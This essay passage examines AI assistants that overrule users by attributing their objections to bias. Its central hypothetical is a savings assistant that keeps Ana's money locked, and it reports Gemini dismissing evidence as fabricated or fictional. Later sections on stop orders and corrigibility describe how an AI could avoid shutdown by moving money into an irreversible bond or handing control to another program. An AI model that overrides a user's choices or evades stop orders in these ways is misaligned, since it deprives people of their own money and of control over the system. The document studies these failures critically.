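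According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. Once it could look up the date, it accepted that Karpathy was right and apologised.

Of these cases, this one is most like Ana's. Gemini 3 explained Karpathy's evidence by his supposed intentions, and did the same with whatever he showed it next. As with Jaynes and Mrs Stewart's cards, more evidence of the same kind didn't help, but a search did because the results didn't come from Karpathy.

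Karpathy's case differs from Ana's in important ways. Gemini 3 treated Karpathy as trying to deceive it, whereas Ana's assistant treats her as deceiving herself. Karpathy's dispute was about the date, which anyone can check, and the model controlled nothing he needed. The model also started from a poor assumption, because people use a model after its training ends and it should have expected the date to be later than anything in its training data. Developers can fix this fault by giving the model the date, but they have no comparable record of Ana's wishes to give her assistant.

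*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes similar behaviour when its writer asked the model to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. A summary of the model's reasoning showed that it had decided to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario". It then carried on editing, so a writer who looked only at the edits might never have known.

Two users of the earlier Gemini 2.5 posted complaints on a Google developer forum, though nobody appears to have verified them. In *Time craziness from the past*, the user sent a screenshot of a phone showing the date, and the model called it hypothetical. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model attributed dates in 2025 to a wrong clock on the user's machine. When the user asked about this, it replied "You are absolutely right!" and apologised, but then repeated the mistake by describing April 2025 as about a year away.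 An assistant could similarly apologise to Ana for the inconvenience and still keep the lock.

### "Take a breath"

Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reports complaints about a milder habit. Some users felt "infantilized" because ChatGPT assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information, and reminded them to breathe and to "stop spiraling". Some cancelled their subscriptions.

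OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its March announcement of a new model, that the previous one could come across as "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It promised fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." In one example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The old model begins by assuring the user that they are not broken, though nothing in the question suggests they think they are.

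The new model leaves that out but still makes claims about the user. It describes the user as someone who tends to want authenticity and depth, judging by how they talk about relationships. It also refers to the user's upcoming move to New York, so it may be drawing on earlier conversations.

OpenAI's examples show that a model may attribute feelings to someone on very little evidence, but the users in them were asking for something, not telling the chatbot it was wrong. Telling a user to take a breath after she had pointed out an error would be much closer to dismissing her complaint as bias. Neither the announcement nor Entrepreneur's account of the complaints describes such a case.

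The company changed the model because users complained in public or left. Ana tried a different approach. A user whose objections to a chatbot fail can close the window, but Ana can't leave while the assistant has her money.

Some researchers want models to challenge users more. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should train language models to improve people's long-term well-being, instead of relying on signals such as how much people use the models. That would bring chatbots' aims closer to that of Ana's assistant. The paper acknowledges that a model's pushback "can become coercive" and proposes letting users choose how much they get and override it.

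### An experiment on the whole chain

None of these studies covers every step from a model's theory about a person's bias to its decision to override her. Researchers could study the full process with a simulated version of Ana's savings account.

The researchers would put a language model in charge of many such accounts and let it keep each one locked, release the money or ask the saver a question. People would play the savers. The researchers would assign each of them values and a budget, so they would know whether the lock was good for that saver.

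The lock would be wrong for one saver in ten, and the savers would complain at the rates we used for Ana. Of the savers for whom the lock was right, one in ten would have a lasting bias. We would give the model records of past savers from which it could work out all these rates. Half the copies of the model would also read a general article about present bias, which shouldn't change how they treat these savers because it would contain nothing about them.

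After each complaint, the researchers would ask a separate copy of the model how likely it was that the lock was wrong, so that the question wouldn't influence what the assistant did next. They could compare the answers with the correct probability, which passes one half at the third complaint. If the stakes are equal, the model should release the money at that point. But if the article makes the model act as though half the savers were biased, complaints alone will never lead it to release the money.

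The researchers would also need to record the model's reasons. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has a label for messages in which an assistant explains away counterevidence, for instance with ad hoc excuses or unfalsifiable claims. That would cover Gemini 3's talk of fabricated articles. A further label could mark replies that attribute an objection to the saver's state of mind. Blaming present bias would do little harm if the model still released the money after the third complaint. The model would make the full mistake if it also barely changed its estimate and kept the lock on savers who needed their money.

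Some savers could attach a garage bill to their second message, to test whether specific evidence has more effect than another complaint without evidence. Others could write the same request in a calm or an angry tone. Tone could matter a great deal in the simulator described in *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025), where a robot receives commands of uncertain risk and can comply, refuse, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. A person's low trust or bad mood makes the robot more likely to refuse, and a plain refusal worsens the person's mood. Someone annoyed by one refusal may therefore be more likely to get another. The designers wrote that rule into the simulator, but an experiment could show whether a language model had learned something similar.

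The model might also suspect that the savers were invented, and this time it would be partly right. If it released the money because it thought someone was testing it, the result would be weak evidence of how it would treat Ana. The researchers would have to read its reasoning for signs of suspicion, as the writer with the newsletter did, but the model might not have written its suspicions down.

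## Tests that a claim of bias should pass

Some objections come from bias, and an assistant that could never consider that possibility would be little help to a smoker who wants to quit. But Ana's assistant accepted its explanation without checking it. There are several ways to check, though each has a weakness.

### Evidence from outside the dispute

Two friends splitting a restaurant bill each add a 20% tip and work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have been right equally often in the past, and neither is tired or drunk. The first friend could argue that the answer is $43, so the other must have made a mistake, and her answer therefore gives him no reason to doubt his own.

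The philosopher David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, rules out this argument with a principle he calls Independence. When someone disagrees with me about a claim, I should judge how far to trust her without relying on my own reasoning about that claim. Otherwise I could dismiss anyone, even a roomful of experts, on the grounds that they disagree with me and I am right.

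Ana's assistant breaks this rule when it reasons circularly from her low savings to present bias. Without the estimate she disputes, its only evidence is that she spends money after payday and has asked for more of it, which would also be true of someone who simply wanted to use her own money.

Ana's history could provide independent evidence. Suppose she had asked four times to break a similar commitment, and each time had written a few weeks later that she wished the assistant had refused. The assistant could then expect her to regret a fifth request without assuming anything about how much she ought to save.

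An argument from Adam Elga, another philosopher, shows what goes wrong without such evidence. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and nobody tells either of you which horses won. Whenever you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times and conclude that you were the better judge. But you have only compared your opinions with your friend's, which can't show which of you is better. Elga concludes that if you had no earlier reason to favour yourself, you should think it equally likely that either of you is right.

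Ana's assistant could make the same mistake. If it marks each of her objections as a probable error, it will soon have a long record of supposed errors that it never checked. It may still have good reasons to trust itself more than her on some matters, such as compound interest, where it can test its calculations against known answers. But it hasn't tested its judgment that way on whether she needs her car.

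### Why people who disagree look biased

People easily break this rule. In the experiments in Kennedy and Pronin's *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008), participants saw people who disagreed with them as biased. Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* describes one experiment, in which participants considered a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was, and whether her position was moderate or extreme made no significant difference.

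Believing that someone is biased also affects how people treat that person. In another experiment, participants said how they would deal with a US senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. Some had read a profile that portrayed the senator as prone to bias, and others had read one that portrayed the senator as objective. Nearly everyone preferred cooperation, but those who had read about a biased senator were readier to attack the senator's credibility and less inclined to listen. Kennedy and Pronin found that people see such hostile responses as a further sign of bias, so each side's suspicions grow.

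Something similar could happen to Ana. The assistant refuses her first request because it thinks she is biased, she writes a much angrier letter, and the assistant takes her anger as a sign that it was right.

Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, traces this partly to naive realism. People tend to assume that they see things as they are, so any objective person with the same facts should agree with them. When someone disagrees, they first suppose that she is missing some facts, and if she isn't, they conclude that she is biased. Ana's assistant skipped the first step, since it never asked whether either of them was missing anything.

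These findings are about people, and an AI may not share the tendency. The models Liu and colleagues tested mostly overestimated how rational people are. But even without human psychology, an assistant can reason this way by treating its own estimate as a fact and then looking for an explanation of why someone rejects it.

### Objections to Independence

Thomas Kelly objects that this approach can give good reasoning too little weight. In his example, the evidence supports a 20% probability for some claim. One person works this out, while another, with an equally good record, misjudges the evidence and says 80%. If both move to 50%, the first person seems to have gained nothing by reasoning well.

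Christensen replies that the disagreement is only one piece of evidence. The original evidence still counts against the person who said 80%, so his 50% is less reasonable than hers. She responded sensibly to misleading evidence. Similarly, Ana's assistant may be right about the lock, but it can't dismiss her on that basis, because a mistaken assistant could make the same argument.

Other critics point to disagreements that seem too strange to take seriously. Suppose you work out a restaurant bill several times, on paper and with a calculator, and get $43 every time. Your friend seems to have been just as careful but says $45. You would reasonably suspect that something was wrong with her, and the critics say you could suspect this only by relying on your own answer.

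Christensen thinks you don't have to. Two people who check this carefully almost never get different answers, so if they do, one of them is probably joking, drunk or only pretending to check. You know that you aren't doing any of these things, but you can't be as sure about her. You could have worked this out before you saw the bill, so the argument doesn't depend on your answer being $43.

Ana mostly has the advantage in this sort of private knowledge. She knows whether she is sober, whether she means what she wrote and whether she owes the garage money. The assistant can recheck its arithmetic, but that won't reveal a bill missing from its model.

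Trick questions raise a harder problem for the principle. If you nearly fall for a trap in a puzzle and then meet someone who gives the answer you nearly gave, you can tell from your own reasoning how she probably went wrong, and it seems fair to use that knowledge. An assistant might similarly notice that the penalty for early withdrawal is easy to misread, and suspect that Ana has misread it. But it can show her the correct figure and ask whether she still wants her money.

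*Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives further counterexamples to Christensen's principle and to a revised version of it. The exact wording of the rule is therefore still in dispute, but none of the cases above would let the assistant defend its estimate by citing a bias it inferred from that same estimate.

The rule could also seem to require too much when someone disputes nearly everything. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says that Elvis appeared in his waffle and told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. If you set aside everything this man disputes, you have almost nothing left to judge him by. Christensen answers that you should change your mind only to the extent that you have good independent reasons to think the other person is well informed and reasons well. You don't have to change your mind just because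 you can't prove that you are the better judge.

Ana's objection would still count under this version, because the assistant has good reason to think she knows her own week better than it does. But the version protects objections less as a dispute expands to cover more questions. Elga discusses two friends who disagree about abortion and many related questions. He suggests that if one of them set aside her views on all these questions, there might be no fact about how reliable she thought the other was. Christensen isn't sure this is right, since she would still know that her friend was intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments.

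An assistant could easily exploit Elga's exception, and the people it misunderstood most would have the least protection. If it disagreed with Ana about her savings, insurance and holidays, it could claim to have no neutral basis left for judging her.

### Predictions that could fail

If present bias explains Ana's letter, she should stop objecting once the bias is gone. The assistant can test this by deciding how to remove the bias, writing down what she should say afterwards if the explanation is right, and then asking her.

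As with the January question about money in June, the assistant could ask Ana whether she wants the account to open at a later date, such as in two months. If present bias was her only reason for objecting, she should choose to keep the lock.

This question could also remove a good reason for objecting. If Ana needs to pay the garage by Friday, money in two months won't help her, and she might well say that the account can stay locked. The assistant would then wrongly conclude that present bias had motivated her letter. It should instead ask whether she would want access to the money if a similar bill came up in two months, which removes the temptation of immediate cash but keeps the bill.

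In the earlier calculation, the assistant initially gave itself a 0.10 probability of being wrong. Because it strongly suspected bias, Ana's first complaint raised that probability only to 0.12. Suppose the question removes the bias completely. Whether or not she was biased before, Ana should then object with probability 0.1 if the assistant is right about the lock and 0.8 if it is wrong. Her objection would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 8, as it did before the assistant considered bias.

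After the first complaint, the odds that the assistant was wrong were about 0.142 to 1. If Ana still objects, the odds become 0.142 × 8, or about 1.14 to 1. That is a probability of 0.53, so the assistant should release the money if the stakes are equal. If she withdraws her objection, the probability that it is wrong falls to 0.03. Either answer changes the probability a lot, whereas another letter like her first would have barely changed it.

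| What happens after Ana's first complaint | Probability that the assistant is wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.12 |
| The bias is gone and she withdraws her objection | 0.03 |
| The bias is gone and she still objects | 0.53 |
| She still objects, but there was only an even chance that the question removed the bias | 0.21 |
| She still objects, and the assistant blames a second bias that it considers 75% likely if it is right | 0.15 |

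As the fourth row shows, if the assistant can't tell whether its question removed the bias, Ana's second objection is much weaker evidence, and asking the same question again won't help much.

The last row shows how the assistant could explain away the result. Suppose Ana still objects, and the assistant decides she must resent being told what to do. If it now thinks this second bias is 75% likely, assuming it is right about the lock, its probability of being wrong rises only to 0.15. It could then have a friend of hers ask the question, in case she resents machines, and blame a third bias when she gives the same answer.

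To prevent this, the assistant should list every bias it suspects, with a probability for each, before it asks. A bias it thinks of only after its prediction fails should start with a low probability. If the assistant thought resentment was only 2% likely, Ana's second objection would still raise the assistant's estimated chance of being wrong to 50%.

A later explanation is sometimes the true one, just as a doctor's second diagnosis can be right after the first fails. Perhaps Ana does resent the assistant. The assistant can test that idea too, but it should state the new prediction first and keep the failed one on record. Otherwise it could keep testing Ana until she failed a test.

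Some biases can't be removed to test their effect. If an AI thinks that evolution has distorted people's concern for their families, it can't find out how they would answer without that influence. The claim might still be true, so an AI that ignored every untestable bias would miss some real ones. But it couldn't tell these from biases it had imagined, so it shouldn't guess that Ana's objection comes from one.

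### The same standard for agreement

The assistant should look for bias as readily when Ana agrees as it did when she objected, because people can accept a bad arrangement out of habit, politeness or reluctance to read the terms.

An assistant can easily read too much agreement into silence. On the earlier figures, a month without a complaint raises its confidence in the lock from 0.90 to 0.94. If half of the customers who want to complain never get round to it, a month of silence should raise its confidence only to 0.91. A complaint would be as strong as before, because procrastination halves the chance of a complaint whether the assistant is right or wrong. So the assistant should take procrastination into account when customers are silent, and would be wrong to consider it only when they complain.

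The assistant should also apply the standard to its own judgment. Psychologists have found that people readily see biases in others that they don't see in themselves, a pattern called the bias blind spot. Pronin cites physicians who accept that gifts from drug companies influence other doctors but think they resist that influence themselves. One reason is that people judge others by what they do but judge themselves by looking for biased motives in their own thoughts. They find none, because bias mostly works unconsciously. In some studies, people who claimed to be more objective showed more bias.

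Ana's assistant could therefore favor locked accounts even if it examined its reasoning and found no sign that it did. It may have learned its idea of a sensible saver from financial advice written for people with steadier incomes.

Telling an AI to watch for bias might not be enough. In *I AM Being Fair*, researchers told participants that liking someone can bias people's judgment of a conflict and asked them to correct for it, but the participants failed to. Pronin describes a more hopeful result: teaching people how little introspection reveals about bias eliminated their bias blind spot. It was still unknown whether they then made better judgments.

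It is safer to look at what the assistant does. An auditor could give it pairs of customer records that are identical except that one saver wants to lock away less money than the assistant recommends and the other wants to lock away more, by the same amount. If the assistant suspects the first saver of bias and praises the second for foresight, it needs independent evidence for treating them differently.

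The assistant may have evidence that regret is more common in one direction, in which case treating both directions equally would be a mistake. In the survey by Börsch-Supan and colleagues, more than half of older Americans wished they had saved more, so the assistant could reasonably expect regret about saving too little to be more common than regret about saving too much. Taken too far, the standard of equal treatment would also leave the assistant with no evidence it could rely on, because it could find some possible bias behind every complaint, every agreement and every estimate of its own.

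### Counting complaints together

When an organisation looks at complaints one at a time, it can blame each on the person who made it. The British Post Office did this for years. From 1999 it installed Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches began to see shortfalls they couldn't explain. The Post Office demanded that they make up the money and prosecuted many for offences such as theft and false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases linked to Horizon.

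Many sub-postmasters later said that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having the same problem. In 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, found in the first volume of his report, published in 2025, that a number of Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate. He also reported that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal.

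The Post Office explained complaints about its Horizon system by finding fault with the people who complained. It accused them of dishonesty or carelessness rather than cognitive bias, and its staff made the decisions, not an AI. It also broke Christensen's rule, because its evidence against a sub-postmaster often came from Horizon, whose accuracy the sub-postmaster was disputing.

Christensen's almanac example helps explain why the number of disagreements matters. Everyone owns a different almanac. Of these, 99% are right 98% of the time, and the other 1% are duds that are right only 1% of the time. You have good reason to be extremely sure that yours isn't a dud. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours once, one of them may well have made an ordinary mistake, and you should become much less confident about that entry. But if it contradicts yours on 17 entries in a row, ordinary mistakes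 can't explain it. One of the almanacs must be a dud, and it is probably the stranger's.

An assistant could use this argument against a customer who objects to everything it does, provided it has independent reasons to trust itself. But if the 17 objections come from 17 different customers, either the assistant has a fault or all 17 customers do. A single fault in the assistant is much more likely, unless something connects the customers.

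A bias that all savers share, such as present bias, could explain any number of complaints, so the assistant's developer has to look at when and where the complaints occur as well as how many there are. Suppose 60 out of 1,000 customers complain in a typical month, but 300 complain in the month after a software update. Their present bias is unlikely to have changed that much in a month, so the developer should suspect the update. The developer could check by restoring the old version for half of the customers and seeing whether their complaints fall.

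A fault that had been there from the start wouldn't cause a sudden rise in complaints, so the developer would have to look for other patterns. For instance, if complaints came mostly from customers with irregular incomes, and the assistant's model assumed a steady salary, that pattern would suggest a fault in the model rather than in the customers' characters.

Pooling can also hide people with unusual needs. If 990 customers are content with the lock and ten object, the assistant appears to work well overall, but it may still be wrong about all ten. A low number of complaints is evidence about the assistant's general model, but the assistant would still need evidence about Ana before deciding that her objection came from bias.

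### Letting people think it over

The assistant claims to know what Ana would want if she thought carefully. It could test that claim by giving her the facts and some time, then asking her again. Her answer after a few weeks of reflection might differ from what a perfectly idealized Ana would want, but the assistant wouldn't have to guess it.

If she changes her mind, how much that proves depends on who ran the discussion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters and professional canvassers. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position, had a text conversation with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The debaters had chosen the positions they expected to argue most persuasively.

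The AIs were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups. Relative to a chat about something unrelated, elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points on average, and the AIs moved them by about 14.

The advantage seems to have come from how much information the AIs could produce. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to a human debater's message length and speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Accuracy mattered less, since true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was making more false claims.

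So if the assistant persuades Ana, her agreement may show only that it is persuasive. Suppose that if the lock is right for her, there is a 60% chance that she will accept it after thinking alone and a 70% chance after a long conversation with the assistant. If the lock is wrong for her, those chances are 10% and 48%, the second taken from the experiment. We start again from a 0.12 probability that the assistant is wrong. If she accepts the lock, that probability falls to 0.02 if she thought alone, but only to 0.09 if she had the conversation.

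The conversation also makes her continued objection less informative, so the assistant would learn more by letting her think alone. If she still objects after thinking alone, the probability that the assistant is wrong rises to 0.24, but if she still objects after the conversation, it rises only to 0.20.

The researchers told the AIs in the experiment to persuade, whereas Ana's assistant might only try to inform. The participants were discussing public policy with a stranger, and people may be harder to persuade about their own money. But an assistant could steer Ana without meaning to deceive her. If it thinks retirement matters most, it might say only true things but explain the case for saving in detail and mention her evenings with friends in one sentence.

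The assistant could reduce its influence by giving Ana a short statement of the facts and letting someone else argue against the lock. Short messages aren't enough on their own, since even the restricted AIs were about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Someone other than Ana should also check what the assistant tells her, because people are poor at spotting false claims.

Time helps as well. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AIs' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Ana's agreement to the lock would mean considerably more if she still agreed six months after the conversation, without any more persuasion. But she can't wait six months to pay the garage, so the assistant would have to decide what to do with her money in the meantime.

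Reflection can also lead to errors. According to Pronin's review, people who carefully analyse the reasons for their preferences can depart from what they truly prefer. Ana might talk herself into accepting the lock because she can easily list reasons for saving but finds it hard to say why her evenings out matter to her. Her objection may be just as strong if she has thought it over and still can't explain why she wants her money.

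## Limits on acting against an objection

Ana's assistant could run every test described so far and still conclude that she is biased. Its designers can also limit how it acts on that conclusion with rules that apply even when it is confident she is mistaken.

Such rules can leave the person worse off. Suppose the lock makes Ana 10 better off if it is good for her and 10 worse off if it isn't, and she has complained many times. If the assistant's suspicion of bias was well founded, keeping the lock is worth about 7.4 to her on average, and she loses that under a rule that forces the assistant to release the money. If the suspicion had no basis, her complaints show that the lock is bad for her, and the rule saves her 10. The rule breaks even when the chance that the suspicion was baseless is about 43%. Designers who trusted their bias model would put that chance lower, so they would have little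 reason to adopt the rule.

The case for a rule is much stronger when one mistake is easier to undo than the other. If a good lock gained Ana only 1, because she could always lock the money up again next month, while a bad one still lost her 10, the assistant should release the money even by its own figures. Keeping the lock would have an expected gain of 0.87 and an expected loss of 1.29.

### More weight for "no" than for "yes"

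Yudkowsky wanted coherent extrapolated volition to be conservative about "yes" and to "listen carefully for 'no'". The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and the more specific the future it steered people towards, the more agreement it would need. As predictions reached more distant future selves, they would also weaken faster as reasons to recommend something than as reasons to warn against it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today can understand. Yudkowsky doubts that this would justify urging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but thinks it probably would justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

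The "no" in this rule comes from the extrapolated selves, so it may not help Ana. She says no to the lock, but the assistant can imagine her at seventy saying no to the withdrawal. To protect her, the designers would have to apply the rule to what she actually says and decide what counts as doing nothing. The obvious choice is whatever would happen without the assistant, so doing nothing would mean leaving her salary in her current account. Each payday transfer would then need a "yes" from her, and a "no" would be enough to stop the next one. To get back the money already in the locked account, she would need a further rule that lets her undo whatever the assistant did on her behalf.

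Making changes easy to block also protects bad arrangements. Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky began to worry that if change needs wide agreement, people may find it too hard to move far from the programmers' first attempt, including its mistakes. He therefore demoted the rules to possible features of a pleasant future world, which the first version of the AI might or might not include.

His rule that a young AI should stop and ask when its extrapolations become too chaotic has a different weakness. If the assistant's models of a reflective Ana gave conflicting answers about this month's salary, it would stop and ask her. But an assistant with a settled theory of her present bias gets the same answer every time, so the rule never requires it to stop.

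### Going only as far as the person will follow

Yudkowsky's rule for friends is that nobody should extrapolate another person's wishes past the point where she would readily agree. He exempts AI from this rule, but it could apply to an AI too. Under it, the assistant would send Ana a short message explaining the case for the lock. It would keep the lock if she accepted the argument and release the money if she still disagreed after hearing it.

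Under this rule, Fred would still get his diamond, but Ana would lose any benefit she could appreciate only after a long education. Worse, an AI limited to short distances would have to accept that Fred wants Steve dead. Yudkowsky classes Fred's rejection of his own plan to murder Steve as a medium-distance extrapolation, because Fred would have to get over his hatred first. The AI would need a separate rule to protect Steve, and that rule shouldn't depend on what Fred wants.

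The limit fails if the assistant predicts whether Ana would agree when it could ask her. A model that is wrong about her savings may well be wrong about what she would readily accept, so her actual refusal has to override the prediction. The designers would also have to cap how much the assistant can explain. Otherwise it could keep arguing until she gave in, which AI systems are very good at doing.

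### Stop orders that bypass the estimate

Carey's games show what a stop order can do when the AI doesn't get to judge it. In the game of safe and risky actions, one AI in ten is faulty and ignores every order. Carey changes the game by hard-coding the AI to shut down on command, so that even a faulty one stops. The human first orders the safe action. A working AI obeys, which is worth 1. A faulty AI starts on the risky path, so the human orders a shutdown, and the result is worth 0. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

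Carey only needed to show that some way of giving orders has a positive value. If the human also orders the risky action whenever she knows it is good, the average using the same figures is 1.45, compared with −1.05 at best without the safeguard. The AI's beliefs are as wrong as before, and when ordered to shut down, it does so without having learned anything from the order.

But a faulty AI will avoid the shutdown button if it can, because people sometimes press buttons by mistake and the only sure way to prevent a shutdown is to stay away from places where one is possible. Ana's assistant could do this without disobeying anyone. On payday morning it could put her salary into a five-year bond that no one can cash early, then obey every order she gave afterwards. It could also hand the account to another company's program that has no stop command.

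Carey's answer is a small shutdown module that can override everything else the AI does, even if the rest of the program is full of errors. The module must be simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously. The AI must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, and should have a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't describe one. For Ana, the bank could hold the module. Her release order would go straight to the bank, and the bank would block any purchase the assistant couldn't resell at a small loss.

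### What a stop order has to leave behind

A stop order is of little use to Ana if it leaves her money where it is. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out three conditions that together make an AI safe to stop:

- Obedience means that the AI really does shut down when the person asks, along with any other programs it has started.
- Vigilance means that the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, stopping would be better for her than carrying on.
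- Caution means that she can stop the AI at any time without ending up worse off than some neutral level.

The last condition prevents an AI from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, if the five-year lock would keep Ana's salary out of reach after she switched the assistant off, she has a reason to keep it running and go on pleading with it.

Carey and Everitt prove that an AI meeting all three conditions leaves the person, on average, at or above a neutral level, which we can set at how Ana would do with no assistant. The guarantee still holds if a vigilant person asks for a shutdown more often than she needs to, but it fails if the person stays silent when she should object. So if Ana's complaints do come from present bias, an assistant that always obeys them deprives her of the gains from saving, but on average it doesn't leave her worse off than she would be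 without it.

An assistant that knows exactly what Ana wants this year can still fail her if it has stopped listening to her and her preferences change. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what he tells it, and in this way switches off whenever that is best for him. This serves his current preferences. But if he came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would give him a utility of −1, when switching it off would have given him 0. They prove that an AI is safe against such changes if and only if it obeys the user and keeps him vigilant, provided the changes themselves don't make him less vigilant.

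The conditions are hard to meet, because someone has to supervise the AI constantly and its designers can't confirm that she is vigilant without some idea of what is good for her, which is the question in dispute. The conditions also allow some manipulation. An AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person might still let it run because the cure mattered more to her. Stopping an AI can also be dangerous, for example if it runs an electricity network. Carey and Everitt say that shutdown should ideally mean handing control back responsibly, which takes longer than just switching the AI off.

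### Obedience on trial

Yudkowsky also has a general safety rule against trusting any part of an AI "until you see that it works better than you do". The trial period that Milli and colleagues propose is one way to apply this rule.

In the simulation, the robot obeyed the first ten orders. For each one, it checked whether any weighting of the features it knew about would make that order the best choice. If nearly all the orders passed, it began to decide for itself. Otherwise, it kept obeying. The check improved the performance of a robot whose model left out something the human cared about, and it didn't worsen the performance of a robot with a complete model.

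The check changes how the assistant interprets an order it can't explain. If the assistant can't use its model to explain why Ana would ask for half her money, it would normally assume she had made a mistake. During the trial, it instead treats the request as evidence against its model, and a few more requests like this would keep it obedient.

The drawback for Ana is that the assistant carries out her slips along with her considered orders. The protection also ends after ten orders. If she gives one order each monthly payday, that takes ten months, and a car breakdown in the twelfth month comes too late to reveal that the model leaves out repair bills. Designers could run the check for as long as the assistant manages the account. They would also have to make the assistant explain her orders by what she values, so that it couldn't use its theory of present bias to pass.

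### Putting deference first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference permanent. It gives the AI five separate goals in a fixed order of priority: waiting for the human's permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task well.

Weights enforce the order of the goals. Suppose the task's outcome scores between −10 and +10, so acting without permission can improve the score by at most 20. If the designers give the AI 11 points for waiting and subtract 11 for acting without asking, waiting is worth 22 points more, so the AI will wait even if it is certain that the human is about to decide badly. Nayebi's weights are larger, to leave room for the goals in between.

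In the off-switch games, the robot acted alone if it had a low enough opinion of the human, and it could also do so when the two knew different things. Nayebi proves that neither condition has this effect here. The guarantee also tolerates imperfect training, because in the one-step version the chance of a violation rises only in proportion to the errors in what the AI has learned. If someone tampers with the AI, though, no general procedure can determine whether the altered version will ever break the rules, so inspectors can only check it over a limited number of steps.

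None of this improves the human's decisions. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible AI can do harm on balance and that an incorrigible one can do good. The proof that people are guaranteed to benefit assumes a vigilant human. Over many steps, it also assumes that the AI's task goes very well even in the worst case, a condition few real tasks would meet.

The protection also depends on what the designers count as acting. In Nayebi's game, the AI asks before it acts. Ana's lock is already in place, so an assistant that left it there might count as fully deferential. To prevent this, the designers would have to treat each further month of the lock as an action that needs her permission.

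Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, remove the competing goals. Their AI's only goal would be to help the person in charge of it (its "principal") guide, correct and control it. It would do other tasks only because the principal asked. They offer this as a vision for research and report no experiments, but they give dozens of short examples of what such an AI should and shouldn't do.

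In an example that resembles Ana's case, the principal likes to get drunk on Friday nights. The AI knows of a drug that would remove the desire, and expects that if it gave him the drug without asking, he would later approve of the change. It suggests that he stop drinking and openly offers him the drug, and he refuses, as it had predicted. The AI doesn't then give him the drug secretly, because it treats that as a way of taking power from him. An AI aiming at his idealized preferences might have taken his future approval as a reason to go ahead.

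Ana would get this treatment only if she were the principal. Potham and Harms expect principals to give their AI instructions for dealing with other people. If the principal is a bank that tells the assistant to keep savings locked, a perfectly corrigible assistant will refuse Ana whether or not it thinks she is biased.

### What the law and developers put in writing

The law already limits when one adult may decide for another. In England, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that a person can make her own decisions unless someone establishes that she can't. No one may treat her as unable to decide "merely because" her decision is unwise, or before all practicable steps to help her have failed.

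Official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* suggest ways to help a person make a decision, such as making her comfortable or bringing in an expert who can help her express her views. If she still can't decide, whoever acts for her must act in her best interests and consider whether another way would interfere less with her freedom.

A designer could borrow the Act's order of steps, though Parliament didn't write it for savings apps. The assistant would presume that Ana can manage her own money. Before doubting that, it would give her the figures in a form she could use. It couldn't cite her request as proof that she was unfit to make it. Because the Act says "merely", an unwise request could still count alongside other evidence, such as signs that she no longer understands what the account is.

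The Act allows capable adults to make decisions that ruin them. Its protection could fail Ana if the assistant also assessed her capacity, because the assistant could relabel her present bias as an inability to decide and carry on as before. Someone else would have to make that assessment.

AI developers have begun to write their own rules. The constitution by Askell and colleagues has a rule about refusals, in addition to those on autonomy and on stopping, and the blogger thezvi quotes it in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. When Claude won't do all or part of a task, it should say so, as a "transparent conscientious objector", but it doesn't have to give its reasons.

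This would have helped Ana a little, because she would have known that the assistant was refusing her and could have taken the matter to someone else. But a conscientious objector refuses to take part, and doesn't usually hold on to the other person's property. An assistant that objected to the withdrawal in this sense would step aside and let the bank handle it.

A commenter on *Claude's new constitution* asks whether developers should want a virtuous AI or a corrigible one. The commenter knows people who prefer OpenAI's strategy, which the commenter sums up as "just make the models obey orders", though OpenAI might describe it differently. These people worry that Anthropic gives its models long-term goals, which could lead a model to conclude that it must get around human control for the greater good. The worry applies to Ana's assistant, which has a goal forty years away and treats her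 objections as obstacles to it.

Writing a rule down also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document. If Ana's savings depended on such a rule, she would want the bank's release order to work even when the model ignored it.

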